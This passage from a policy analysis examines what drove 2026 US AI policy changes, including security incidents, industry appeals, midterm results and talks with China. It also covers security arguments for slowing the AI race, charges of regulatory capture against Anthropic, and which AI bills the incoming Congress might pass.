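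He still opposes a general pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, therefore considers the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's demand to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### What the order of events can explain

| Possible cause | When it appeared | Steps it came too late to explain |
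|---|---|---|
| Security incidents and dangerous capabilities | April, with the announcement of Mythos; then the July hacking disclosure | None for Mythos; the June measures for the hacking |
| Appeals by industry leaders | Early June from Anthropic; late July to September from its rivals | The 2 June order |
| Voter backlash | In polls well before the elections; in the results on 3 November | For the results, everything up to the September summit |
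| A hawkish president's freedom to deal | From the start of Trump's term | None, but it doesn't explain why policy changed in 2026 |

Security concerns best explain the timing. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to the hacking abilities of Mythos, and Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. Trump signed an order on hacking in June but was still dismissing fears of an AI takeover in September. The evidence of hacking was easier to act on because banks and government agencies already knew the damage a cyberattack could do to them.

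Appeals by industry leaders probably mattered more to legislators than to the president. A senator accused of helping China by voting for AI limits can now point out that the heads of the leading American companies asked for those limits. Trump rejected the appeal within two days. Bessent had already discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing summit in May, before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's essay, so the appeals didn't start the talks with China. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the security incidents, because the companies making the appeals had built the models that caused the concern.

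The midterm results can't explain a September summit, though Trump could have been responding to polls. That seems unlikely, because he called the danger a hoax seven weeks before the vote. After his party lost both chambers of Congress, he said he opposed robust regulation, the opposite of what a chastened president would be expected to do. The defeat may have made him keener on a friendly summit. James Chen, a professor of international relations, told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterms.

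A leader known for toughness can deal with a rival and face less political backlash. This hawk's advantage helps explain why Trump could meet Xi three times in a year. Those meetings are little evidence of whether he could win support for limits on American AI, because he never proposed any that would slow it down. It is also unclear whether he still counts as a hawk on China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

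The most likely explanation is that new hacking abilities led to the June measures, the president's freedom to strike deals made talks with China politically easier, and voters and industry leaders mostly changed the prospects for legislation, which doesn't depend on the president alone. This explanation relies on the timing of a few events within one administration, so better records of what officials said privately could prove it wrong.

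### Security as a reason to slow down

People who care mainly about national security can favour restraint without trusting China more. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could leave the United States less safe because China might overtake it, the two countries might go to war, or both might lose control of AI. For example, a race could encourage governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving people less time to catch a mistake.

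War could become more likely even if AI never makes a successful nuclear strike possible. If Chinese leaders feared that American AI would soon be able to find all their missile launchers, they might fire early in a crisis rather than risk losing the missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear power's countermeasures, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear could make leaders more likely to fire early.

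A slower pace can also protect an American lead. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Amodei says his company delayed training partly to secure its next model's weights. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of China and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A six-week delay that prevented theft would leave a lead of seven and a half months. Without the delay, the expected lead would be 9(1 − *p*) months, where *p* is the chance of theft, so delaying leaves a larger expected lead whenever *p* is above about 17%. If the delay made theft less likely but still possible, *p* would have to be higher to justify it.

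Limits can also make American AI less competitive. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if Washington could switch off American AI overnight, both foreign customers and the companies selling it would be harmed. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Customers can download many Chinese models and keep running them whatever either government decides. A predictable process for restricting American models would worry foreign customers less than restrictions imposed by an unpublished letter.

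In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

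An intelligence agency has reason to want a pause like this, which would keep dangerous knowledge from criminals and foreign governments and might also preserve methods the agency could use itself. The reported request would have moved the research under closer government control without stopping all of it. China would have little reason to offer anything in return, so security concerns can lead a government to restrain its own research without making an international agreement any easier.

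### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to benefit themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his August 2026 attack on a plan to test models before release. He called the plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win as a result. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture.

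The economic argument is that large companies can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. A $50 million annual audit bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) compares AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers, which supported federal inspection in 1906. The meatpackers persuaded Congress to have taxpayers pay for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the new standards.

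Exempting smaller companies is the usual answer. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, reserves its toughest requirements for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would require these companies to hire licensed assessors, but amuse warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a shortage of assessors could hold up any challenger that grew large enough to need one. The sponsors anticipated this and would have a government watchdog examine the market every year.

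Anthropic's own framework sets a lower threshold. It covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research budget for AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A well-funded new laboratory could therefore face the rules before it had sold anything. The framework would still exempt nearly all start-ups, but it would cover the few most likely to challenge Anthropic.

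The draft bill that Anthropic gave to some congressional offices supports the critics better than the company's public essays do. It would override some state AI laws. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model. These terms would make it much harder for the government to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June.

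Some advocates of strict safety rules objected as strongly as Sacks, for the opposite reason. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argued that the draft gave up too much state power for too weak a federal standard. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only partly reflected the company's ideas and that some of the newer ones weren't ready for legal text. He promised to revise the section on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than the draft included, such as a power to block training and freedom for states to set stricter rules.

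Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages that are hard to explain as a plan to exclude competitors. Delaying its next model by six weeks gives rivals time to catch up, and on the day it lost Fable it still said the government should have the legal power to block unsafe models. Trump's warning that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's warning that it would protect them.

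Whom a rule burdens depends on its details. A waiting period for the strongest model mainly slows the leader, while expensive audits for everyone mainly hurt small companies. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic can support the waiting period and reject the audits. The company's motives are a good reason to read its bill carefully, but not to reject every limit it supports.

### What the new Congress could pass

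Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Some are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Legislators who want AI regulation can therefore slow it down by protecting their committees' jurisdiction.

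If every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Senate Republicans and, with everyone voting, about 31 House Republicans. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours strong AI rules, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but an override would be hard (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

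Wiblin expects the widest support for protecting model weights from Chinese theft and for tighter chip controls. Congress was already considering stricter chip rules in the annual defence bill, after allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Tighter chip controls are a form of competition, while protecting weights would serve both competition and restraint if developers had to secure one model before training the next. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reports and a required way to shut models down may also attract large majorities.

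A mandatory waiting period would be harder to pass, since it would slow the strongest American developers most and Trump has promised not to slow them down. Its supporters could attach it to a defence or budget bill that he needs. He would then have to decide whether blocking the waiting period was worth losing the rest of the bill.
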